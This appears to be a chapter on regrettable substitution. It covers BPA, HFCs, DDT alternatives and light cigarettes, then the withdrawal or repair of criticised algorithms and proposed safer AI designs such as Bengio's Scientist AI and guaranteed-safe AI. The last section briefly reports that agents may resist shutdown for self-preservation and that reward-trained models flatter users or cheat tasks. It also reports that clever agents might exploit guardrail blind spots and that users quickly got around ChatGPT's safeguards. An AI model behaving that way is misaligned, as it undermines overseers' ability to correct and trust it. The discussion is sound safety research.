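European farmers who gave up GM maize went back to seed whose faults they already knew. Users who move to a new product take a bigger risk, because it may not have been studied closely. Regrettable substitution means replacing a harmful product with one that proves similarly harmful or harmful in another way. When this happens, critics get the change they asked for, but the people or animals they wanted to protect may be no safer.

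### BPA-free plastic

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in hard, clear plastics, food-can linings and the coating on till receipts. It can mimic the hormone oestrogen, and public concern led many manufacturers to remove it and label their products "BPA-free". Some replaced it with bisphenol S (BPS) or bisphenol F (BPF), which have very similar chemical structures.

Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, reviewed research on BPS and BPF, two substitutes for BPA. Of the 1,370 studies their search returned, only 32 had tested for relevant effects, and seven of those used live animals. Where a study had tested a substitute alongside BPA, they divided the substitute's potency by BPA's, so 1 means equal strength. For oestrogen-like activity, BPS averaged 0.32 (range 0.01 to 0.90) and BPF averaged 1.07 (range 0.10 to 4.83). Both substitutes made the uterus grow in young rats, a standard sign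 of oestrogenic action, and zebrafish exposed to BPS laid fewer eggs.

Rochester and Bolden warn against taking a potency of 0.32 to mean that BPS does a third of the harm BPA does, because scientists knew little about how much BPS people take in or how the body breaks it down. For the same reason, tests on cells can't prove that BPS harms people as much as BPA does. Later reviews are mixed. *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects* concludes that BPS is probably worse than BPA for the reproductive system but less likely to damage DNA. *Replacement bisphenols, phthalates, and micro-/nanoplastic exposures in human reproductive endocrinology* rejects both the assumption that all the substitutes are safer and the claim that every one is more hazardous. Manufacturers therefore removed BPA without good evidence that doing so eliminated the danger.

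### From the ozone layer to the climate

As CFCs went out of use, makers of refrigerators and air conditioners replaced them partly with HCFCs, which, unlike CFCs, contain hydrogen. The hydrogen makes most of the gas break down before it reaches the ozone layer. A tonne of HCFC-22, the most common kind, destroys about a twentieth as much ozone as a tonne of CFC-11. Members of the Montreal Protocol accepted HCFCs as a temporary measure and later set dates for phasing them out too. Many manufacturers switched to HFCs, which contain no chlorine and do almost no damage to ozone.

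But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the climate about as much as 1,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2009 the atmospheric scientist Guus Velders and colleagues projected that, without new limits, HFC emissions in 2050 would warm the climate 9–19% as much as that year's carbon dioxide emissions. Much of the growth would come from air conditioning in developing countries.

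Governments had known about this problem since at least 1997, when they listed HFCs in the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, among the gases that industrial countries should limit. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, was thus encouraging companies to adopt gases that the Kyoto Protocol was meant to limit. In October 2016, members of the Montreal Protocol resolved this conflict by adopting the Kigali Amendment, which brought HFCs under the ozone treaty. Industrial countries agreed to cut their use of HFCs by 85% by 2036, and most developing countries by 80% by 2045.

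### What farmers sprayed after DDT

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) turned many Americans against the careless use of insecticides, above all DDT. DDT lasts for years, collects in body fat and becomes more concentrated as one animal eats another. In June 1972 the EPA cancelled nearly all its remaining uses in the United States, effective at the end of the year. The delay gave farmers time to switch. Meanwhile, the government prepared Project Safeguard, a training programme in the use of what the EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) calls "highly toxic organophosphate substitutes".

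Organophosphates such as methyl parathion block an enzyme that nerves need, and a large dose can kill a farmworker within hours. In *Consolidated DDT Hearings*, EPA head Ruckelshaus (1972) recognised that these chemicals were more acutely poisonous than DDT and could harm birds that landed on treated fields. He still considered them the lesser risk because they break down faster and do not seem to travel far. Careful users could also limit the damage, for instance by not spraying where rare birds nest. Users could not control DDT this way, since it had turned up in whales far from any farm.

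This was a reasonable judgement about wildlife, but it shifted some of the danger to the people who mixed and sprayed the chemicals. Carson had described organophosphate poisonings in the same book, so the change fell well short of what she wanted. The ban was only one cause of the change. The EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) reports that DDT use had already fallen from nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971, partly because insects had become resistant and more effective insecticides had appeared. From the 1990s, farmers replaced many organophosphates with neonicotinoids, which France later banned to protect bees.

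### Low-tar cigarettes

Cigarette makers responded to criticism by selling new versions of their product. By the 1950s, researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer and used tar, the sticky residue of the smoke, to produce tumours in animals. Companies added filters and later sold "light" cigarettes that produced less tar in a standard test. Health authorities endorsed lower-tar cigarettes in the 1960s, reasoning that smokers who could not quit would at least take in less of what caused cancer.

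A machine carried out the test by taking a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute. By this measure, the average American cigarette's tar fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), a review by the US government's cancer research agency. But people smoke for nicotine, and they adjust their smoking to get it. They compensated for weaker cigarettes in several ways:

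- **Puffing more often.** Across 32 studies, smokers waited 34 seconds on average between puffs. If a cigarette burns for eight minutes, the machine takes about eight puffs and such a smoker about fourteen.
- **Drawing harder.** Larger, faster puffs pull in more smoke, and some smokers also inhale more deeply.
- **Covering the holes.** Manufacturers made tiny holes in the filter that let in air and dilute the smoke. In one brand, air made up 83% of each machine puff. The machine left the holes open, but smokers often blocked them with their lips or fingers.
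- **Smoking more cigarettes.**

Smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, so smokers who maintained their nicotine intake also kept inhaling as much tar. The National Cancer Institute concluded that people who switched brands by choice seemed to compensate completely. Companies had designed cigarettes to make this easy, and an internal study in 1975 found that smokers got as much tar and nicotine from a light cigarette as from a regular one. Robinson, Stiles and colleagues, all from the cigarette company R.J. Reynolds, objected in *Does smoking of ultra-low 'tar' cigarettes result in reduced intake* that nobody had ever intended the machine test to reflect what people inhale, though companies printed its results in their advertisements.

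The evidence on disease seemed to conflict. Many studies had found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar brands. But lung cancer deaths among white American men rose until 1990, and women's were still rising in 2001. Two large American Cancer Society studies, more than 20 years apart, also found that the risk to smokers had risen while measured tar fell.

The National Cancer Institute suggested that the favourable studies had compared the wrong people. Smokers who chose light brands cared more about their health and may have quit more often. Many studies also compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day. If a man goes from 20 regular cigarettes a day to 25 light ones and his risk stays the same, comparing him with someone who smokes 25 regular ones will make the light brand look safer than it is. The institute's review concluded that fifty years of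 changes in cigarette design had brought no demonstrated benefit to public health.

Light cigarettes may have done harm, because companies aimed them at smokers who were thinking of quitting. The companies' scientists had found promising methods for making a cigarette that really was less toxic, but the companies had a reason not to develop one. To advertise it as safer, a company would have had to admit that its other cigarettes caused disease.

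### Why the first substitute is often a poor one

The substitutes that are easiest to adopt are among the most likely to repeat the original harm. A substitute that works in the same machines and recipes as the old product is often chemically similar to it and may share its harmful property. Companies still prefer such substitutes. *Multiple-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessments of Chemical Alternatives (MCDA-ACA)* explains that redesigning a product so that it no longer needs the chemical is often more complicated and may cost more.

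Rules that name a single substance encourage companies to switch to a close chemical relative, since doing so is enough to comply. The European Union first restricted PFOS, a member of the PFAS family, in 2006, but regulators took nearly two decades to propose restricting the whole family. *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks* (Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) cites this delay as an example of regulators acting too slowly on early warnings.

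New chemicals also tend to look safer than they are. Under the EU's REACH law, companies have to supply less safety data for chemicals sold in small amounts, so a new one may not have been tested for long-term toxicity. Officials who compare it with a chemical that scientists have studied for decades may assume it is safer only because less is known about it. Companies may also test a substitute only for the danger that made the old product controversial. In the late 1990s, for example, firms replaced solvents known or suspected to cause cancer with 1-bromopropane. *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks* reports that cases of severe nerve damage among workers emerged within months.

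Deadlines add to the pressure to accept whatever is ready. Dosunmu and colleagues found that companies may focus on complying in time at the expense of developing something better. Their conclusions come from official documents and 31 interviews with regulators, company staff and other specialists. This evidence helps explain how poor substitutions happen, but not how common they are. Critics may feel the same pressure, since after a long campaign they have good reason to welcome the first replacement and move on.

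### Testing substitutes without protecting the old product

One remedy is to regulate related chemicals as a class. American law already requires officials to consider the combined effect of pesticides that poison in the same way, as *Advancing the science on chemical classes* notes. In 2024 the EU banned BPA from most food packaging and included other bisphenols that it classifies as hazardous. But members of a class can differ a good deal, as the bisphenols do, so a broad ban may remove a safe product along with the dangerous ones. It also affects more companies, so regulators face more opponents and have to collect more evidence.

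Alternatives assessment is a more selective remedy, in which a company or regulator compares the candidates' hazards, likely exposure, performance, cost and effects from manufacture to disposal before choosing a replacement. But the old product usually stays on sale in the meantime. When an American court overturned the 1989 asbestos ban, partly because the EPA had not studied the substitutes enough, most of the products it covered remained legal. Weis (2016), in *The Value of Alternatives Assessment*, asks for processes that are "thoughtful yet efficient", but these aims can conflict.

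Regulators can reduce the conflict by attaching the tests to the new product, so the ban doesn't have to wait for them. Dosunmu and colleagues propose that officials sort new chemicals into green, amber and red groups before companies may sell them. Amber and red chemicals could get temporary registrations of two to five years, with limits on exposure while testing continues. But quick tests using computer models or cells still can't reliably detect whether a chemical causes cancer or slow poisoning, so some harmful chemicals would probably pass as green.

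A temporary exemption can also support the search for a substitute. In 1973 and 1974 the EPA let Washington and Idaho use DDT against the pea leaf weevil because farmers had no other effective treatment. The agency limited each registration to 90 days and provided for further tests of three possible replacements.

### When an imperfect substitute is worth having

Critics who insist on a harmless substitute may prolong much greater harm than an imperfect one would cause, and HFCs are the best example. Over a century, a tonne of CFC-12 warms the climate about as much as 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly seven times as much as a tonne of HFC-134a. Replacing CFC-12 with the same amount of HFC-134a therefore avoided the ozone damage and about 85% of the direct warming. In 2007 Velders and colleagues estimated that the Montreal Protocol had already done far more for the climate than the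 Kyoto Protocol's first targets would.

Under the accounting rule given earlier, the harm from HFCs (H1) was well above zero, but the reduction from CFCs (H0 − H1) was still very large. HFCs were nonetheless a poor choice wherever hydrocarbons were practical and safe, as in household refrigerators, where the German hydrocarbon models did the same job with far less warming.

An invented example shows how the rule applies when substitutes become available at different times. An old product causes harm of 50 a year. Substitute A is ready now, and substitute B, which causes harm of 2 a year, will be ready in ten years. All three are equally useful, and each switch costs 20. The table gives the total harm and switching costs over 20 years.

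| Course of action | If A does harm of 10 a year | If A does harm of 40 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old product | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Switch to A and stay with it | 220 | 820 |
| Wait for B | 540 | 540 |
| Switch to A now and to B later | 160 | 460 |

Switching twice, first to A and then to B, is best in both columns. When A is only slightly better than the old product, people may adopt it and stop looking, which results in a harm of 820, much more than waiting for B. Light cigarettes were worse than either version of A because they did about as much harm as regular ones and may have kept people from quitting.

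Members of the Montreal Protocol kept looking for better substitutes, and the search has continued since the Kigali Amendment. Carmakers have replaced HFC-134a in many new cars with HFO-1234yf, which causes very little warming. It breaks down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water, and scientists disagree about how much harm that will do. The PFAS restriction that five European countries proposed in 2023 would cover this refrigerant.

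## Why some criticised AI systems are withdrawn and others repaired

Many AI systems make decisions that people used to make, so their critics seldom have to invent an alternative. A clerk can check a benefit claim, a nurse can judge how much help a patient needs, and a sergeant can decide where to send a patrol. But having a fallback is not enough to make organisations drop a criticised algorithm as easily as European farmers gave up GM maize. Some organisations dropped theirs within days, while others defended the algorithm for years, or altered it and kept it.

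### Three collections of cases

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, compared 40 campaigns against algorithms, ranging from chatbots to facial recognition. They found the cases through research articles, three databases of AI incidents, and conversations with activists and academics. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms and were still using the other 16. For each case the researchers built a timeline from news reports, court papers and social media posts, then looked for events that recurred. They grouped these into six phases:

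1. **Discovery.** People learn that the algorithm exists, or that it does harm.
2. **Diagnosis.** Critics test its outputs or ask for documents about how it was chosen.
3. **Dissemination.** They take their evidence to the press, the public or politicians.
4. **Dialogue.** The owner answers the critics, sometimes by denying the harm.
5. **Decision.** The owner repairs, keeps or abandons the algorithm, or a court or legislature ends its use.
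6. **Death.** The owner moves to another way of working, and people whom the algorithm harmed may seek redress.

The phases can overlap, repeat or be missing. Many owners tried to repair their system before withdrawing it. Most withdrawals were the owner's choice, and those that needed a court took years. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement over an algorithm that set care budgets.

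Johnson and colleagues compared quick withdrawals with slow ones and picked out seven factors: whether the people affected used the system themselves, what the owner hoped to gain, how many other processes depended on the algorithm, whether the public knew about it, whether outsiders could test it, how visible the criticism was, and how ready lawmakers were to act.

How much an organisation depends on a system matters most for the question of alternatives. An organisation can switch off a chatbot on its website and change little else. An algorithm that allocates care is harder to remove, because budgets and staffing depend on its results, which somebody would then have to produce another way. Such dependence is entrenchment on a small scale, and Johnson and colleagues advise owners to plan and budget for a back-up before they need one.

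The researchers chose the 40 cases for variety and for the amount of public information about them, so the 60% that ended in withdrawal doesn't measure how often criticism succeeds. They identified the seven factors by reading the cases closely, without a statistical test, and relied on public sources that may leave out an owner's real reasons.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a larger pool of 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and controversies for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal". After removing systems that had come back or had not involved AI, they were left with 91 abandoned systems, about 4% of the entries. Owners abandoned 85% of these after deployment.

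A database of incidents mostly misses projects that end quietly, so Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who build or manage AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects and five that the respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned. The table shows how many cases involved each kind of reason for abandonment, and a case could involve several.

| Reason for abandoning the system | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
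|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from people affected, staff or others | 45 | 8 |
| Law and regulation | 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development, including poor performance | 23 | 14 |
| Priorities and support within the organisation | 10 | 9 |
| Cost, time or lack of expertise | 4 | 9 |

The paper's text gives slightly different counts for some of the database figures, but the differences are too small to affect the contrast. Part of the contrast comes from the sources, since people report a system to an incident database because they think it did harm. The survey is small and its respondents volunteered, but it suggests that an organisation may drop a system for reasons its critics never mention. Stanford University, for example, cited running costs when it took down Alpaca, a language model that critics said produced misinformation.

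The third collection, *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), lists 61 systems, all in public services, that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned in advance. Doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of these decisions, criticism or protest from civil society to 26, critical reporting to 24 and legal action to 19. Since the collection contains no systems that survived, it can't show which of these factors determined whether a system was stopped.

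None of the three studies treats the availability of an alternative as a separate factor. The closest evidence is in Chappidi and Singh's survey, where three projects were abandoned because buying a tool or hiring another firm would be cheaper or easier than building one. Buying or hiring may, however, only replace one AI system with another. Anything more about alternatives has to be inferred from individual cases, which also differ in many other ways.

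### Exam grades in England

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. For A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, schools sent in two judgements about each pupil in each subject: the grade the pupil would probably have got, and the pupil's rank among classmates. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected teachers to be generous, so it used an algorithm to bring the grades into line with earlier years. In outline, the algorithm worked as follows:

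1. It took the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous three years.
2. It adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous pupils had.
3. It gave out the resulting set of grades in order of rank.

Teachers' grades counted in full only for very small classes. In a larger class, even the most able pupil was unlikely to get a top grade if nobody at the school had recently earned one.

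Pupils received their results on 13 August and learned that the algorithm had lowered nearly 40% of their teachers' grades. They protested in the streets, and four days later the government and Ofqual agreed to give each pupil the teachers' grade, or the algorithm's if that was higher. Johnson and colleagues count this among the few cases in which an owner reversed an algorithm's past decisions for everybody.

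The fallback was unusually convenient. Officials could not have gone back to exams at a few days' notice, but schools had already submitted a teacher's grade for every pupil that summer, so officials could replace the algorithm's results without a new assessment.

Other pressures also hurried the decision. Hundreds of thousands of families got the bad news on the same morning, while universities were filling their places, and Scotland had abandoned a similar system days earlier. An owner under that much pressure might have accepted a worse fallback.

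The teachers' grades were generous. In 2019, about 25% of A-level grades in England were A or A*. The algorithm would have raised that share to 28%, and the teachers' grades raised it to 38%. Universities suddenly had to find places for many more students who had met the conditions of their offers. The algorithm was still unfair to individual pupils, as its critics had shown.

### Home care in Arkansas

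Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person needed. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm called RUGs, which sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire and set the hours for each group. Many people's hours fell sharply. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32.

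Nobody at the state agency could explain to one recipient why the algorithm had cut their hours. The recipient asked officials to turn it off and return to human assessment. Few critics could give a better answer to Crawford's demand for a viable alternative, because the state had used human assessment until it adopted the algorithm.

Officials defended the algorithm anyway. Ending its use took about three years, a campaign by recipients and legal aid lawyers, and a state court ruling in 2018. The court objected that the state had adopted the algorithm without following the proper procedure for new rules. Officials then had to quickly set up another process and train assessors. The old practice had been a good fallback in 2016, but by the time the court ruled, the state had to rebuild part of it.

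One likely reason for the delay is that officials didn't want the fallback. Johnson and colleagues found that some owners valued automation because it took decisions away from people, such as nurses or letting agents, who had "too much empathy" to cut hours or raise rents. An agency that adopts an algorithm to limit nurses' discretion will not find a return to nurses' decisions acceptable, even if recipients do. Ofqual also wanted to limit discretion, but its algorithm lost public confidence within days, and ministers had more to lose by keeping it than by dropping it.

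The people affected also had much less power. They were ill or disabled, lived far apart, and often did not know that an algorithm had made the decision. Johnson and colleagues found that systems used on people without their knowledge lasted longer than consumer products, whose users could see what was wrong and complain.

Missouri's experience shows how earlier notice can help. The state published its plan for a similar algorithm before using it, so legal aid groups and researchers could test it first. Home-care nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients, and the results helped show that many people would lose care. Critics had this evidence of harm while the old system was still running, which is one way to avoid Collingridge's dilemma.

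### Fallbacks elsewhere

Other governments also kept faulty algorithms when they could have gone back to human staff. For two years, Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment fraud despite the system's known problems. It then returned to human assessment, which state law required from 2017. Australia's "robodebt" system sent thousands of false debt notices over nearly four years, according to Redden and colleagues. In both cases, the people accused had to prove that they owed nothing.

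The US National Eating Disorders Association, by contrast, withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, within days and without a ready fallback. In May 2023 the public learned that the association had dismissed its helpline staff and meant to direct people to Tessa instead. An activist then posted screenshots of Tessa giving advice, such as counting calories, that could trigger an eating disorder. A vice-president accused her of lying, but two days after her post the association announced that it would shut Tessa down.

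The association had just got rid of the people who could have done the work, so its users lost both services, though other organisations ran helplines. Tessa was easy to withdraw because little else depended on it, and for a charity meant to help people with eating disorders, giving harmful advice was worse than giving none. Doing without it was therefore the better option under the accounting rule. The case is only weak evidence against the claim that critics always need a replacement, because Tessa had been running for little more than a year and was barely established.

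### Repairing facial analysis

Criticism of facial analysis software at first led to its repair. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three products that guess whether a face in a photograph is male or female. It used 1,270 pictures of lawmakers from three African and three Nordic countries, according to Quartz's *If you're a darker-skinned woman, the best facial recognition software frequently thinks you're a man*. All three products were much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

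Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii in December 2017, giving the companies two months to respond before the public release. They then named all three publicly, so a company that did nothing would look worse than its competitors.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The gap in the table is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

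| Product | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |

Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 18 to 30 percentage points, though every product still did worst on them. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the companies in the first audit improved because it had named them. Nobody had run the same test on Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their products may have been improving too.

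"Gender Shades" was easy to answer with a repair because it identified a measurable fault that engineers could reduce, for instance by training the software on more varied faces. Customers could keep using the same product, and nobody had to find an alternative to facial analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru could make their criticism with a better test, without having to build a better classifier.

The repair may have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) reports an audit of several tasks, including guessing gender, the task on which Microsoft and Amazon had already faced public audits. Their gaps on that task were only 0.25 and 0.5 points, while Clarifai's was 19.1. But even the products of previously audited companies still had large gaps on other tasks. Public audits may encourage companies to fix only what auditors measure, much as cigarette makers designed their products around the smoking machines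 used to test them.

Many critics had a more basic objection that better accuracy could not address. A system that recognises everyone equally well also lets the police track everyone equally well, so people who object to the tracking may consider the repaired version worse. *Saving Face* likewise warns that reducing performance gaps on a task may not be the most ethical aim. For critics who think the task should not be done at all, the relevant alternative is to use no such system.

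The evidence about accuracy later helped those critics get some systems withdrawn. Johnson and colleagues found that many organisations cited *Gender Shades* when they suspended the sale or use of facial recognition. Redden and colleagues counted 13 American cities that had banned it. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to American police forces. Two years later, Microsoft announced that it would retire the gender-guessing feature it had successfully repaired.

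### PredPol and partial withdrawal

One company can sell the same software to many customers, so withdrawing it in one place may change little elsewhere. PredPol's software used records of past crimes to predict where new ones were likely, and police sent patrols there. The Los Angeles police began working with the company in 2011. A local campaign group, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, objected that the predictions directed police towards Black and Latino neighbourhoods, and pressed the department's inspector general to investigate. The resulting review found a range of problems.

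The Los Angeles police department stopped using PredPol in 2020, according to Redden and colleagues, though Johnson and colleagues say it let the contract lapse in 2019. The police chief cited the cost, at a time when the pandemic was straining budgets. The campaign against PredPol may still have mattered, because officials looking for savings are more likely to cut a programme that has become an embarrassment. The department could also return to planning patrols without PredPol, as it had done for decades.

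Palo Alto also dropped the software, but public records showed that the company still had contracts with dozens of American cities, many of them previously undisclosed. It renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023 SoundThinking, which sells a gunshot detection system, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property and has kept versions of the prediction software.

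Johnson and colleagues count a product as abandoned if at least one customer has given it up, so they include PredPol among their 24 successes. Chappidi and Singh use a stricter definition, which excludes many systems that owners had only suspended or altered. Uber, for example, stopped testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but resumed in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants and kept selling the rest. Several people in the survey also expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects when they had more time or staff.

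A supplier often loses little when one customer stops using its system. In 2023 Arkansas agreed to pay $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut using an algorithm, while interRAI, the organisation that had developed the algorithm, paid nothing. Unless suppliers share that liability, each new group of critics may have to prove the same harm to a different customer.

A ban on a whole class of uses avoids some of this repetition, because it still applies when a company changes its name. Pittsburgh had tried predictive policing for more than a year before residents learned of it from a research paper. Students campaigned against it, and in June 2020 the city said the trial had ended. Three months later the city council banned predictive policing, so that the police could not buy a similar product from another company. The bans that Johnson and colleagues found all applied to the use of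 a technology and left companies free to develop it, so a supplier shut out of Pittsburgh could still look for customers in other cities.

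## Safer alternatives proposed for advanced AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are building agents, which are systems that plan and take actions to reach a goal. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that executives such as Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis justify this work by its potential to cure disease or solve climate change. No older practice offers what these developers hope to provide, whereas police who lose their prediction software can plan patrols as they did before. Critics of this work have proposed other kinds of AI, and some have begun to build them.

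Their proposals answer different criticisms:

| Feature that critics attack | Main worry | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| General autonomous agents | They may pursue goals nobody intended | Scientist AI, tool AI |
| Opaque training | Nobody can explain a model's behaviour or prove that it is safe | Guaranteed-safe AI, documented models |
| Scale | Training uses more data than anyone can check, and a lot of energy | Smaller models |
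| Concentrated control | A few companies decide what everybody's AI does | Publicly owned models |
| Replacement of labour | Systems that do whole jobs may cost people their work or lower their pay | Systems that assist workers |

An alternative that removes one of these features may keep the others. A public university could train an autonomous agent. A car that provably never hits a pedestrian could still put a driver out of work, and a monopoly could own the best tool for helping nurses.

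### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, wants to build AI that understands the world but does not act in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that self-preservation helps a capable agent achieve almost any goal, so the agent may resist being turned off. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals. Such a system could help scientists with research, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

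Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a design with four main steps:

1. Software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. "The author wrote that X" is a fact even if X is false. Only such things as measurements, proofs and completed computations count as direct evidence about the world.
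2. A model called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, given that data. To explain why somebody wrote X, it has to consider whether X is true, along with other explanations, such as that the author was selling something.
3. Developers train the Predictor only to explain a fixed set of data. They never adjust it according to what happened after somebody used one of its answers.
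4. Ordinary program code, which people can inspect, decides what to ask the Predictor and what to do with its answers. Before the code releases an answer or allows an action, it asks the Predictor how likely that is to cause certain harms.

The third step is the largest departure from current practice. Developers now reward a model for answers that people like or for actions that complete a task, so a model can score well by flattering users or cheating on the task. A Predictor trained in the proposed way is not rewarded for flattery, because people's reactions do not affect its training.

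*AI Safety* (2026) gives an example of the fourth step, in which an agent proposes to install a software patch and the code compares the predicted consequences with safety limits. If the Predictor estimates a 0.1% chance of serious failure without the patch and 1% with it, the odds of failure rise about tenfold, from 1 to 999 to 1 to 99. Bengio and Richardson's version measures this rise as the change in the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about 2.3 here. If the limit is 2, the code blocks the patch and can switch to a safer fallback.

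The 2026 paper also proves a limit on how often training would produce a dangerous Predictor:

**chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R**

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those that fit the data about equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

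Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a Predictor could assist a complicated harmful plan only by underestimating the danger in many related answers, and random errors are seldom that consistent. They expect C to be small because training doesn't reward the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Both expectations are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a real model. The proof's measure of danger is also limited to what an ideal reasoner could infer from the training data, so the proof doesn't cover hazards that the data doesn't reveal.

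The proof does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or groups of Predictors that interact. Of these, misuse matters most for the claim that the design is an alternative to agents. The 2025 paper acknowledges that someone could ask a Scientist AI how to achieve a goal, carry out its advice, report the results and ask again. The whole system would then be an agent, even though the Predictor inside it had no goal.

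Most of the progress by late 2026 was theoretical. The 2026 paper specifies what the software in the first step must do but gives no complete method for doing it. None of the abstracts on LawZero's research page reports a trained Scientist AI. One describes experiments in which existing models could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity.

In July 2026, LawZero had about 40 staff and had not settled on a product (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to their models. That month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which it called essential for training and testing the main components at scale. Bengio later said that LawZero had turned to goals it could reach sooner because AI was becoming dangerous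 faster than he had expected (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

Adding a guardrail is a smaller change than replacing an agent, since the agent stays in use. A guardrail can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the agent. Suppose an agent proposes a disastrous action once in 1,000 tasks and the guardrail misses one such action in 100. If the two failures are independent, a disaster gets through once in 100,000 tasks. But a clever agent might find the actions that the guardrail misjudges. Bengio therefore thinks the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent, and hopes that donors, governments or AI companies will pay to train one at the scale of frontier AI, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

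### Proving that a system is safe

Another group of researchers, including Dalrymple, Skalse and Bengio, would require a mathematical guarantee before anyone relied on an AI system in dangerous work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that testing can miss failures. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Even a million miles of driving without an accident shows, with 95% confidence, only that the accident rate is below about three per million miles. That figure assumes that roads and other drivers stay the same.

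A guaranteed-safe system combines an AI with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure, that others can check.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a company that makes DNA to order. The world model would relate molecular structure to disease, the specification would forbid sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the verifier would show that the risk from an order was below a fixed limit. A household robot is a harder case, because the model would have to cover every kind of home and the specification would have to define harm to the people in it. In either case, the proof is only as reliable as the model and the specification, so they suggest watching for signs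 that the model is wrong and keeping a simpler back-up controller ready.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that guarantees of agent safety have firm limits. They show that no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent built on a language model, whether it will run something equivalent to a given dangerous program. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can always determine this in principle, but the problem belongs to a class with no known fast general method. They also show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

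This rules out a universal safety checker, but engineers can do without one by building only the systems they know how to prove safe and rejecting the rest, including some that would have been harmless. The result about groups is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to certify agents one at a time.

Proofs have already worked for small pieces of software. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British government research programme, cites an American project that put verified components into real machines, including a manned helicopter. The components, which included seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. But the work needed to produce a proof has usually grown too fast with a system's size to be practical for large systems, and the programme hopes that AI can do much of it.

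Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this programme. It first set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper", which would let through only outputs that came with a guarantee, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only in that way. It has since moved away from both aims:

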